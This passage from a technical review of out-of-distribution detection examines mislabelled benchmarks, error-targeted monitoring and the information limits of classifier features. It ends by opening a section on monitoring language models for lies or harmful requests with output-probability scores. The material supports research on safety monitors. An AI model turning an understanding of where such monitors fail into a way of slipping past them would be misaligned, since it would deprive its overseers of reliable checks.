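| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 44.9 | 5.8 | 87% |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 16.9 | 72% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 18.8 | 71% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1 | 33.1 | 55% |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | 80.2 | 65.0 | 19% |

Error has fallen fast on most older benchmarks, and the plant photographs are nearly solved. Researchers have replaced solved benchmarks with harder ones, which is much of the reason the error rate on the hardest benchmark of each period has stayed above 60%, so that steady rate is weak evidence of a floor. The 655 images are hard partly because they were selected from images that people had mistaken for members of an ImageNet class. The 65% error rate on them therefore does not estimate how often a deployed system would miss an ordinary outlier.

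The error declines slowly for fine distinctions, seemingly less because of the features than because of how detectors use them. An oracle on ViT-G/14 misranks ID and OOD images only about 5% of the time, and SigLIP2-g misses 6% of the hardest images when given the right names. Neither figure is a proven lower bound, but both are far below the error on similar images of the best usable detectors, which have to work without knowing the outliers.

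Larger models can detect outliers better when their pretraining happens to cover them. Size alone doesn't determine which inputs the user wants to count as outliers. A network may have excellent features for distinguishing a concert tuba from a French horn, but if the training images labelled "French horn" include tubas, a detector can't learn from the in-distribution data that the difference matters.

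## Which measured errors are real and which ones matter

The miss rates reported so far count every accepted image from an OOD test set as an error. They are too high if some of those images actually show ID classes. Even a real miss may do little harm if the model's answer is still right, for example when it labels a cartoon cat as a cat.

### ID objects in OOD test sets

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets used with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

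| Test set | Images that contain an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists: Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1k class. Other overlap is accidental, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. The "striped" class of Textures often shows zebras, which are also an ImageNet-1k class, so the chance-level performance that Li and colleagues reported on "striped" may be partly due to networks correctly recognising a zebra.

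Mislabelled test images limit the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose a test set has 1,000 "OOD" images, of which 400 contain ID objects. A perfect detector flags the 600 real outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts about 380 of the other 400, so its measured FPR@95 is 38%. Its AUROC is 0.8, because it ranks the real outliers perfectly but can't separate the mislabelled images from other ID images. In general, if a share c of the test set is mislabelled,

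best AUROC = 1 − c/2 and FPR@95 of a perfect detector = 0.95c

A worse detector can get a better measured FPR@95. One that accepts 60 of the 600 real outliers as ID and detects the ID object in only half of the mislabelled images scores 26%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found photographs where this happens. One shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, and the test counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted that as a correct rejection. The same effect must be present in current results on Places. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives a best FPR@95 of 25.3% there for EVA02-L, although nearly 60% of the images contain ID objects, so the detector must be flagging many of those images as OOD.

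Removing the mislabelled images lowered the measured FPR@95 of a vision transformer and widened the gap between detectors. On Species, the rate fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score and 25.6 points for MSP. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained an ID object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They excluded anything that fits even one of the names in an ImageNet-1k class definition. For example, the orangutan class lists both the Bornean species and plain "orangutan", so a Sumatran orangutan doesn't count as OOD. They also dropped images they couldn't decide about, which makes NINCO cleaner but removes borderline cases that a deployed system would meet.

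Serious errors remain on the clean images. The best combination of network and detector, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as ID, mostly classifying them as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of donuts, which it classified as bagels. The photographs contain the information needed to detect the seals, since a similar network trained on ImageNet-21k labels correctly classified 92% of them as fur seals.

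### New content or a new look

A test set without ID objects can still differ from ImageNet in its source and style, which gives detectors an easier cue than the unfamiliar class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tries to remove that cue by taking its OOD images from ImageNet-21k, where they were collected in the same way as the ID images.

They first discarded every ImageNet-1k class, along with all broader and narrower categories. They also discarded all living things, because the category tree is unreliable for them. "Herbivore", for example, contains images of cattle but has no link to the cattle class. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the ID ones, and six more removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Six hours is less than a second per image, so some ID objects may remain.

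Yang and colleagues compared these images with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes. When a separate network measured images from both sets as equally distant from ImageNet-1k, the energy score, ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes. In a harder test, the detectors had to rank photographs of new classes as more OOD than sketches of known ones. MSP ranked 46% of the pairs correctly and ViM 32%.

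Even with untrained networks, detectors showed some of this bias, tending to flag blurred images as OOD and accept noisy ones as ID. A network with random weights has no training distribution, so its OOD scores shouldn't separate ImageNet images from any others. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors did perform at about chance level.

Most of the advantage of newer detectors disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Across 13 convolutional networks, MSP averaged an AUROC of 0.846 on OpenImage-O. ASH-B, a version of ASH, scored 5.5 points higher, ViM 4.3 and the largest logit 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP averaged 0.798. ASH-B scored 0.3 points lower, ViM scored the same and the largest logit scored 0.7 points higher.

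This seems to conflict with results on NINCO, where Mahalanobis and ViM clearly beat MSP for a pretrained vision transformer. The networks probably explain much of the difference, since Yang and colleagues used ones trained only on ImageNet-1k. The images also differ. ImageNet-OOD has no living things, while more than half of NINCO's classes come from the Species dataset. Cleaning therefore doesn't produce one correct ranking of detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that a detector can do well on natural photographs and still fail on much simpler images. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white or gray image, such as a broken camera might produce, while MSP flagged them all.

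### Mistakes as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect a model's mistakes rather than novel inputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and their ideal monitor flags everything else. With this definition, no one has to decide how bright a photograph must be before it counts as OOD.

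One network classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, and 80.4% when their brightness was doubled. Suppose a system receives 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and a perfect OOD detector flags all the brightened ones.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, accepted | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened images, flagged | 8,040 | 1,960 |

The detector has an AUROC of 1 for OOD detection, but when used as a safety monitor, it misses 24% of the network's mistakes, and 80% of its alarms are for images that the network classified correctly.

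Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each. Even when the OOD images all came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in most tests. That percentage depends on how common new classes are. If one input in a hundred is from a new class and the network is 93.7% accurate on the rest, 10,000 inputs include 100 from new classes and about 624 ordinary mistakes. The detector misses all the ordinary mistakes, which are 86% of the total.

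The choice of target also changed which detector looked best. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of mistakes but not the largest share of OOD inputs. The share of mistakes it caught rose from 75% to 77% when Guérin and colleagues drew the boxes without the training images that the network had misclassified. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based aircraft landing, likewise treats OOD detection as a rough proxy for finding errors and recommends keeping the two goals separate.

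### Where novelty and error coincide

The case against OOD detection is much weaker for semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes the model wasn't trained on. Every prediction on these inputs is wrong, so flagging them can't discard a correct one. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and their perfect detector flagged no correct predictions in the tests with new classes. It still missed the model's mistakes on ID inputs, but a second score could be used to detect those. A hospital that wants to catch a disease absent from the training data still needs to detect novelty.

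Whether an answer is right can depend on what the labels mean to the user. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class, but if "dog" in effect means "animal" to the user, the answer "dog" is useful. Similarly, the broader label remains correct for new subtypes of a known class. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis score ranked unseen subtypes as slightly less novel than familiar ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.47. The score failed to detect novelty, but this causes harm only where the network also gets the class wrong.

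### One score for both kinds of error

Selective classification lets a classifier decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, add inputs from new classes to this problem. An accepted mistake on an ID input costs β, an accepted OOD input costs 1 − β, and a correct answer costs nothing. The monitor should keep the average cost of accepted inputs low:

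risk = [β · (accepted ID mistakes) + (1 − β) · (accepted OOD inputs)] / (all accepted inputs)

Under this target, a monitor should reject both ID mistakes and OOD inputs, so it no longer needs to tell them apart. But it needs to separate ID mistakes from correct answers, which many OOD detectors do badly. Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images. The table gives the share of unwanted inputs that still passed.

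| Accepted (%) | ID mistakes | OOD images, average of nine sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 |
| SIRC (MSP with ViM's residual) | 52.1 | 35.0 |

The energy score catches more OOD images than MSP but fewer misclassified ID images. These networks misclassify 19% of ID images, so if both errors are equally bad, energy is the better choice only when more than about 30% of all inputs are OOD.

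Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when using the largest logit as the score. It beat MSP by 0.7 points of AUROC at detecting new classes in ImageNet-OOD, but lost by 2.8 points when misclassified ID images also counted as targets. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. The largest logit's advantage came from giving misclassified ID images more ID-like scores, which helps on a novelty benchmark but is the wrong behavior for a safety monitor.

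SIRC, the method of Xia and Bouganis, keeps MSP as its main score and adds a second signal that matters mostly when it is unusual. One version uses ViM's r(x), which grows as the features leave their usual subspace. If r(x) is u standard deviations above its ID average, the score is

C(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) · (1 + exp(u − 3))

For ordinary features, u is near 0 and the second factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks inputs as MSP does. At u = 6, the factor is 21. An input with an MSP of 0.9 then scores −2.1 and ranks below an ordinary input with an MSP of 0.5, which scores about −0.5. But if MSP is 0.9999, the score at u = 6 is only −0.002, so a wrong answer given with near certainty can still pass unless the features are even more unusual.

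The average gain combines very different results on individual OOD sets. SIRC reduced the share accepted from 56.8% to 11.0% on random noise and from 36.6% to 19.8% on Textures. On classes closely related to the ID ones, the share was 59.7% with MSP and 60.0% with SIRC.

### A benchmark for both targets

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measure both goals together. Their monitor accepts an answer only if an OOD score and MSP each pass their own threshold. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the monitor accepts and the network classifies correctly. The benchmark reports

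F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

for the best pair of thresholds. A ResNet-18 with 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 can reach at most 87.2 out of 100, because recall can't exceed accuracy.

| F1 on CIFAR-100 (out of 100) | With near-OOD images | With far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| ViM alone | 59.9 | 55.1 |
| MSP and ViM | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| MSP and GRAM | 67.4 | 59.2 |
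| MSP alone, network retrained with SURE+ | 70.7 | 61.4 |

A second score helps somewhat with far-OOD images but hardly at all with near-OOD ones. (The far-OOD figures are lower, probably because those sets contain more images, which reduces precision.) SURE+, a training recipe that combines stronger data augmentation with other changes, helped more than any added score, partly by raising the network's accuracy to 81.7%. But CutMix, another change to training, made the network's own mistakes harder to spot even though it improved accuracy and the detection of handwritten digits.

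A pair of scores can't do worse than MSP alone in this benchmark, because the thresholds are chosen on the test data. In a more realistic experiment, the thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then tested on MNIST digits. MSP alone scored 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9 and the pair 26.0. The pair scored 31.9 when the thresholds were chosen on the digits themselves, so not knowing the outliers lowered its result by 5.9 points, far more than the 1.6 points gained by adding ReAct to MSP. The benchmark's near-OOD results for ImageNet also need some caution, because they include SSB-hard, in which about 40% of the images contain ID objects.

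### What stays irreducible under each target

The best monitor for both kinds of error follows from a short calculation. Let q(x) be the probability that an input is ID, given the mix of inputs the system receives, and m(x) the true probability of its most likely ID class. If OOD inputs have no right answer and the classifier picks the most likely class,

P(answer is correct | x) = q(x) · m(x)

When both errors are equally bad, the monitor should accept the inputs for which this product is highest. The same product worked as a cautious score for classifiers with an added outlier class. A designer can estimate m from labelled ID data, but q still depends on the OOD density. The impossibility results for detection without assumptions therefore still apply to new classes, even if the stated goal is to catch mistakes. A similar limit applies to covariate shift, since a designer can't tell from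 ID data alone how accurate a network is on brightened images.

The criticism that classifiers discard features they don't need also applies whether the goal is to detect novel inputs or mistakes, because a dog that a network confidently calls a cat is both novel and misclassified. The criticism that logit-based scores confuse ambiguous ID photographs with OOD ones is much weaker when the goal is to detect mistakes, because a monitor for mistakes should often reject ambiguous photographs.

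Changing the target also adds its own irreducible error. If 1,000 ID images each have an m of 0.9, even the best classifier will get about 100 of them wrong, and no monitor that uses only the image can identify which ones. An OOD detector doesn't have this error, because all 1,000 images are ID.

Designers can measure mistakes on ID inputs before deployment, but not misses on unknown outliers. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to choose a threshold that, with 95% confidence, keeps the error rate among accepted images below 5%. Using the entropy of the predicted probabilities, the monitor accepted 84.8% of test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. Adding a feature-distance score reduced the share accepted to 80.6%. On its own, distance was also worse than MSP at finding mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.923. The experiment tested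 only one network and a simple distance. The threshold's guarantee holds only while new images come from the same distribution as the 1,000 labelled ones, so in a hospital it wouldn't cover a patient with a disease missing from the labelled data.

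## Whether the missing information is absent or only unread

A missed disease is an error whether the goal is to detect novelty or mistakes. If a scan of the unknown disease produces the same activations as a familiar scan, the information is absent, and only a different network or an earlier layer can help. If the activations differ but the detector's score doesn't depend on the difference, the information is present but unread, and a better detector could catch the disease on the same network. Benchmark results don't distinguish these cases, because the AUROC is low in both.

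When a supervised probe used as an oracle succeeds, it shows that the information is present but unread. When it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple or have seen too few examples.

### What later layers can lose

By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no step of a network's computation can add information about where the input came from. If d records whether an input is ID or OOD,

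I(d; logits) ≤ I(d; features) ≤ I(d; input)

where the mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that a reveals about b.

The likelihood ratio shows how a network loses this information. For features z = e(x),

p_out(z) / p_in(z) = average of p_out(x) / p_in(x) over the ID inputs x with e(x) = z

Suppose one photograph has probability 0.1 under the ID distribution and 0.001 under the OOD distribution, and another has the reverse. Their ratios of OOD to ID probability are 0.01 and 100, so the first is strong evidence for ID and the second for OOD. If the network gives both photographs the same features, and no other input shares them, those features have probability 0.101 under each distribution. The ratio is then 1, and the features provide no evidence for either distribution. Merging inputs with equal ratios loses no evidence, so a network can discard a lot of information without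 making the best possible detector less accurate.

We can tell from the weights what the network discards in its last step, from features to logits. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a score based on the angle between an input's features and the directions that do affect the logits. It reached an AUROC of 0.955 on Textures, higher than any logit-based score they tried on the same network. Scores of this kind did worse on iNaturalist, probably because they don't take into account which class an input resembles.

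The inequality limits only the best possible detector, which knows both distributions. A detector built from ID data alone can improve from one layer to the next. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* applied the same distance score to several layers of Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and names objects in photographs. The score had an AUROC of 0.650 on the last hidden layer and 0.769 on the logits. Because the network computes the logits from that hidden layer, the layer contains at least as much information as they do, but the distance score made poor use of it. Such a score can gain more from discarding irrelevant directions than it loses from discarding some relevant ones.

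### A proof that training discards the domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that the information is often absent. They consider classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a network choose between two diseases, so they expect training to remove whatever distinguishes X-rays from other images. The network may then fail to flag even a handwritten digit as out-of-distribution.

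Their theorem splits the input into class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of them. It assumes that training finds a representation z that keeps everything relevant to the label and minimizes

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term penalizes every bit of information that z keeps about the input, and the second rewards bits about the label. The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, which means the representation contains no information about the domain features.

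The proof compares representations by their size. All those that keep everything relevant to the label have the same I(z; y), so the second term of the loss is the same for each. The network computes z from x without randomness, so the first term equals the entropy of z, and the smallest of these representations has the lowest loss. Recording which of two equally common diagnoses applies takes 1 bit. A representation that also recorded which of two equally common scanners took the image would take 2 bits and have a higher loss.

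Both assumptions are strong. Class and domain features are seldom fully independent, and real networks don't compress this far. Under full compression, every image with the same label would have identical features, and a distance score couldn't detect anything. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that compression is usually partial and use Fano's inequality to extend the argument. If in-domain and out-of-domain images are equally common, any detector that reads z has an error rate P that satisfies

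H(P) ≥ 1 − I(domain; z)

where H(P) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability P. With 0.1 bits about the domain, a detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time. To be wrong only 1% of the time, it needs at least 0.92 bits.

The argument has another gap, which partial compression doesn't explain. The training loss measures information in bits over the training data, which all come from one domain. Suppose a feature is 0 for every X-ray but would be 1 for a photograph. It never varies in training, so its entropy is zero and keeping it doesn't increase the training loss. The theorem shows that preserving the difference between domains doesn't reduce the training loss. This is a weaker result than the "inevitable" loss of information that Yang, Kar and colleagues describe.

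### Features that detect one kind of outlier

Yang, Kar and colleagues tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, they withheld a third of the classes to use as OOD inputs from the same domain and fine-tuned networks on the rest. For OOD inputs from other domains, they used digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and everyday photographs. They compared the fine-tuned networks with a small version of DINOv2 whose pretrained weights they left unchanged. The table gives averages over ten of the datasets.

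| FPR@95 (%) | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, MSP | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, energy | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbors | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Unchanged DINOv2, nearest neighbors | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 nearest neighbors | 64.3 | 2.5 |

(The paper's discussion suggests that it counts OOD as positive, in which case these are rates of false alarms and not of misses.)

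The pretrained features give an error of 0.9% on images from other domains, but 79.7% on new classes from the same domain. The combined detector in the last row gets most of the benefit of both the pretrained features and the fine-tuned network. It first flags any image whose DINOv2 features are too far from those of the training images, with the cutoff set so that 99% of training images fall within it. It then applies the fine-tuned network's detector to the remaining images.

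A few unusual training images can make this filter much less accurate. The eleventh dataset, which contains images of rocks, includes a marble countertop, and outliers like it raised the cutoff so much that the combined detector's error on other domains was 52.5%. Lowering the cutoff to cover 98% of the training images reduced the error to 27.9%.

To test whether DINOv2 succeeds because its pretraining included similar outliers, Yang, Kar and colleagues used chest X-rays as the OOD data for a classifier of colon tissue, assuming that neither was in DINOv2's training data. The error with DINOv2 was 0.1%. They contrast this with 41.0% for ReAct on the fine-tuned network, but MSP on the same network had an error of only 3.3%. The fine-tuned network had evidently kept enough information to recognise most of the X-rays as OOD.

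The remaining results are also evidence against complete collapse. On other domains, the Mahalanobis score made fewer than half as many errors as MSP, although both used the same fine-tuned ResNet-50. For networks trained on kidney tissue, MSP had an error of 76.6% and Mahalanobis 3.8%. By Fano's inequality, the features of those networks held at least 0.74 bits about the domain, out of a possible 1. Much of the information that seemed to be missing under MSP was therefore available to the Mahalanobis score.

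Yang, Kar and colleagues say that they don't measure the information directly. Good detection sets a minimum on how much is present, but poor detection is compatible with any amount. They explain the 79.7% by saying that DINOv2 lacks features specific to the classes in a narrow domain. But DINOv2 could have such features, and a nearest-neighbor distance could miss them if they make up a small part of the total distance.

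### What training without labels can miss

In an earlier paper, *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that the opposite loss can occur in networks that train without labels on a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same image. If the substitute task depends only on one part of the input and the labels depend only on another, independent part, a fully compressed representation contains no information about the labels, a result they call label blindness.

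For example, a network can match two copies of a photograph of a face by hair, skin and lighting. If these are independent of facial expression, the network can discard the expression. Training it only on happy and angry faces doesn't prevent this, because those faces have the same mixture of hair, skin and lighting as any others. A detector that uses a network that has discarded expression can't flag a surprised face as new.

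The proof relies on the same kind of compression as the theorem about domains, so it has the same weakness in practice. Its broader conclusion, that no label-free detector can work for every choice of classes a user might make, is easier to accept. It follows from the no-free-generalization theorem, which Yang, Yu and Desell build on. For any representation that discards some information about the input, there is a labelling that it can't predict but a fuller representation could.

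To test this, they withheld a quarter of the classes from datasets of facial expressions, car models and food. They call the withheld classes adjacent OOD, since a withheld expression may even appear on a face from the training data. The table compares an ordinary classifier with three label-free methods and with CLIPN, a variant of CLIP that detects OOD images without training on the ID images.

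| AUROC | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Matching altered copies, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Predicting rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Filling in hidden parts of the image | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The label-free methods performed close to chance except on food. Some of them do well on ordinary benchmarks, where ID and OOD images differ in many ways unrelated to the labels. CLIPN beat the classifier on cars and food. Its training captions often named the make and model of a car, whereas a caption containing "angry" might describe a picture of a fist. Captions are a kind of label, and they help when they describe what the user cares about.

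These results fit the theorem, but a distance score near chance is only weak evidence that the features lack the missing information, because a trained probe might still recover the expression from them. Label-free training can also preserve class information. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang, Yu and Desell found that training a network to match altered copies of the same image gave decent detection of withheld classes. The classes in those datasets look less alike, so features that identify an image also tend to identify its class.

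### Crystals that even a trained probe can't separate

In the crystal tests described earlier, Yu and colleagues used a linear probe to check whether the features contained the information that the detectors missed. Five properties, four network designs and 15 rules for dividing the crystals gave 264 usable settings. They attribute a failure on a property to the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features, if the probe's average AUROC on that property is below 0.55. They attribute it to the detectors if the probe's average is at least 0.55 and exceeds the average detector's AUROC by at least 0.05.

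By this standard, refractive index and shear modulus count as failures of the detectors. In some of those settings, the probe reached an AUROC of nearly 1 while the best detector stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. The probe's average was only 0.60 because these settings were a minority. The label also depends on comparing the probe with the average detector, since its lead over the best detector was only 0.03 for refractive index and 0.04 for shear modulus, below the cutoff.

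The encoder fails on bulk modulus, formation energy and phonon frequency. Yu and colleagues checked the probes by shuffling the ID and OOD labels 100 times in each setting, to see how well a probe does by chance. For refractive index and shear modulus, the real probe clearly beat the shuffled ones in more than a quarter of settings. For the other three properties, it did so about as often as chance predicts, and a small neural network used as a probe never exceeded 0.629.

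This result would be the best evidence that information can be absent, but it is suspiciously strong. Halides such as table salt compress far more easily than carbides. A network that predicts bulk modulus accurately should give lower values for halides than for most other crystals, so a probe could separate them using the prediction alone. The features must contain at least as much information as the prediction, because the network computes the prediction from them. Probes near chance on every rule suggest either that the networks predict badly for the OOD groups or that something went wrong between the network and the probe. Until other researchers repeat the experiment, it is safer to treat it as weak evidence for absence.

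The missing information may also matter less to a user who mainly wants to find bad predictions. In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks' predictions were no worse on the OOD crystals than on the ID ones. In the other 153, distance-based detectors did better the more the prediction error grew from ID to OOD crystals, and this increase explained 45% of the variation in the best detector's AUROC. However, even the best detectors were far from reliable.

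### A signal that a trained reader finds

Balachandran argues that the information is usually present. The work began with the scanned-document benchmark that counted memos, a training class, as OOD. A supervised reader of the same activations separated memos from the other documents perfectly, but this didn't reveal a hidden OOD signal, because the memos were ID and the detector correctly accepted them. Correcting the benchmark's mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

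Balachandran then reproduced the mistake on purpose with four image classifiers. In 20 settings, one or more training classes served as OOD data. When the detector's ID examples included those classes, the better of two detectors had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78. After Balachandran removed the classes from the ID examples, without retraining the network, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00. The supervised reader scored at least 0.96 throughout. The features were identical in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from changing the ID examples.

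In 19 settings without this mistake, the supervised reader scored between 0.87 and 1.00. The table shows some of these settings, along with the score of the best of three detectors fitted only on ID data. In the document and Macintosh rows, the network never trained on the OOD class.

| AUROC | Best ID-only detector | Supervised reader |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images against house numbers | 0.999 | 0.999 |
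| Film reviews against newsgroup posts | 0.927 | 0.994 |
| Other documents against memos | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Other documents against résumés | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Other documents against scientific papers | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| Other newsgroup posts against Macintosh hardware | 0.595 | 0.882 |

Balachandran's title, *Decodable but Not Detectable*, exaggerates the contrast, since most of these detectors work fairly well. But a modest difference in AUROC can correspond to a large difference in missed inputs. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector's AUROC of 0.888 on résumés would mean an FPR@95 of about 47%, and the reader's 0.992 would mean about 4%.

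Detection also depends on how a network arranges the information. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the supervised reader scored only slightly higher on a vision transformer (0.977) than on a ResNet-50 (0.953), but the best ID-only detector scored much higher on the transformer (0.919) than on the ResNet-50 (0.635). Most of the transformer's advantage therefore came from features that suited a simple distance measure, rather than from additional information that the supervised reader could find.

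### Why a distance score misses it

A detector fitted on ID data lacks information about which direction separates the OOD inputs, and it can also weight the directions badly. Balachandran shows how this weighting goes wrong with the Mahalanobis score.

Let Δ be the difference between the average OOD and average ID activations. In each independent direction i, let λᵢ be the variance of the ID data and sᵢ the share of Δ's squared length that lies along it. The separation between the averages is

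Mahalanobis: ‖Δ‖² Σᵢ sᵢ/λᵢ

ordinary distance: ‖Δ‖² Σᵢ sᵢ

The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, so it gives most weight to directions in which ID data barely vary. These are also the directions where a small error in estimating the variance distorts the score most. If the true variance in one direction is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.001, an ID input adds about 10 to the squared distance there, with a standard deviation of 14, when it should add about 1, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A shift of three standard deviations in another direction would be a strong OOD signal, but it adds only 9 on average, so noise from the one badly estimated direction can hide it.

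Balachandran measured this in four settings, using the 77-number summary of how each network reacts to disturbances. The tenth of directions with the most variance contained 86% to 94% of the squared shift, and the tenth with the least variance contained at most 0.5%. Yet the lowest-variance tenth supplied 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis separation. Replacing the Mahalanobis score with ordinary distance raised the AUROC for distinguishing film reviews from newsgroup posts from 0.868 to 0.908.

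Ordinary distance isn't a general remedy. When the OOD data were sentences from Multi-NLI instead of newsgroup posts, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.808. The Textures results of Wang, Li and colleagues are a clearer counterexample, because ViM's residual r(x), which ignores the directions of greatest variance, detected textures on its own even better than the angle-based score did. Texture images evidently differ from ID images in directions where ID features vary little, while Balachandran's outliers differ mostly in directions where ID features vary a lot. This is another case of the dependence on OOD data that Li and colleagues describe.

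### Which layer to read

A network's early layers help a simple detector, even though they can only lose information, because they remove some of the variation in lighting, position and background that dominates distances between raw pixels. This supports the compromise in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, which uses the deepest layer before those that serve only the ID classes. In Faster R-CNN, that layer is the last stage of the backbone, and it gave the highest AUROC, averaged over two OOD datasets. The ID datasets were PASCAL-VOC, which contains photographs of everyday objects, and BDD100K, which contains road scenes.

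| Layer used for the distance score | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 2 | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| Backbone, stage 3 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| Backbone, stage 5 (last) | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| First hidden layer for the ID classes | 0.602 | 0.882 |
| Second hidden layer for the ID classes | 0.650 | 0.866 |
| Logits | 0.769 | 0.841 |

In a second object detector, Deformable DETR, the AUROC on PASCAL-VOC fell from 0.929 at the end of the backbone to 0.488 in the later layers. This fall doesn't prove that the later layers lost the information. According to the paper, a trained linear probe can still use what remains there, while a distance score dilutes evidence held in only a few directions.

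The scoring method can change which layer looks best. The distances in the table are ranks among ID objects of similar size, because small objects and those cut off by the edge of the photograph have unusual features even when the objects are familiar. Without this correction, the logits did better on PASCAL-VOC than the last backbone stage, 0.780 against 0.742. Some of the separation also comes from the background. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data and OpenImages as OOD data, the score separated background patches with no detected object at an AUROC of 0.735.

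*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) proposed using an earlier layer because features that separate the classes may be unsuited to recognizing OOD inputs. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attached detectors at many depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last two detectors caught most of the OOD images from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which show complex scenes and objects, while the first seven caught most of those from three simpler datasets. Early layers responded to color and texture and later ones to objects and scenes, so a designer who can use only one layer must guess which kind of outlier to expect.

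## What the limits mean for monitoring language models

Developers who monitor a language model also have to choose whether to examine its input and output text or the activations in between. A monitor usually has to find something other than novelty, such as false answers, lies, requests for help with a crime, or conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. None of these has to be unusual, since the text that language models learn from contains many lies and accounts of crimes. Still, the monitors closely resemble the detectors for image classifiers, so they may share some of the same faults.

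### Monitors that read the output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The cheapest monitor averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer y,

c(y) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens, and flags answers with a low average. This is the counterpart of MSP.

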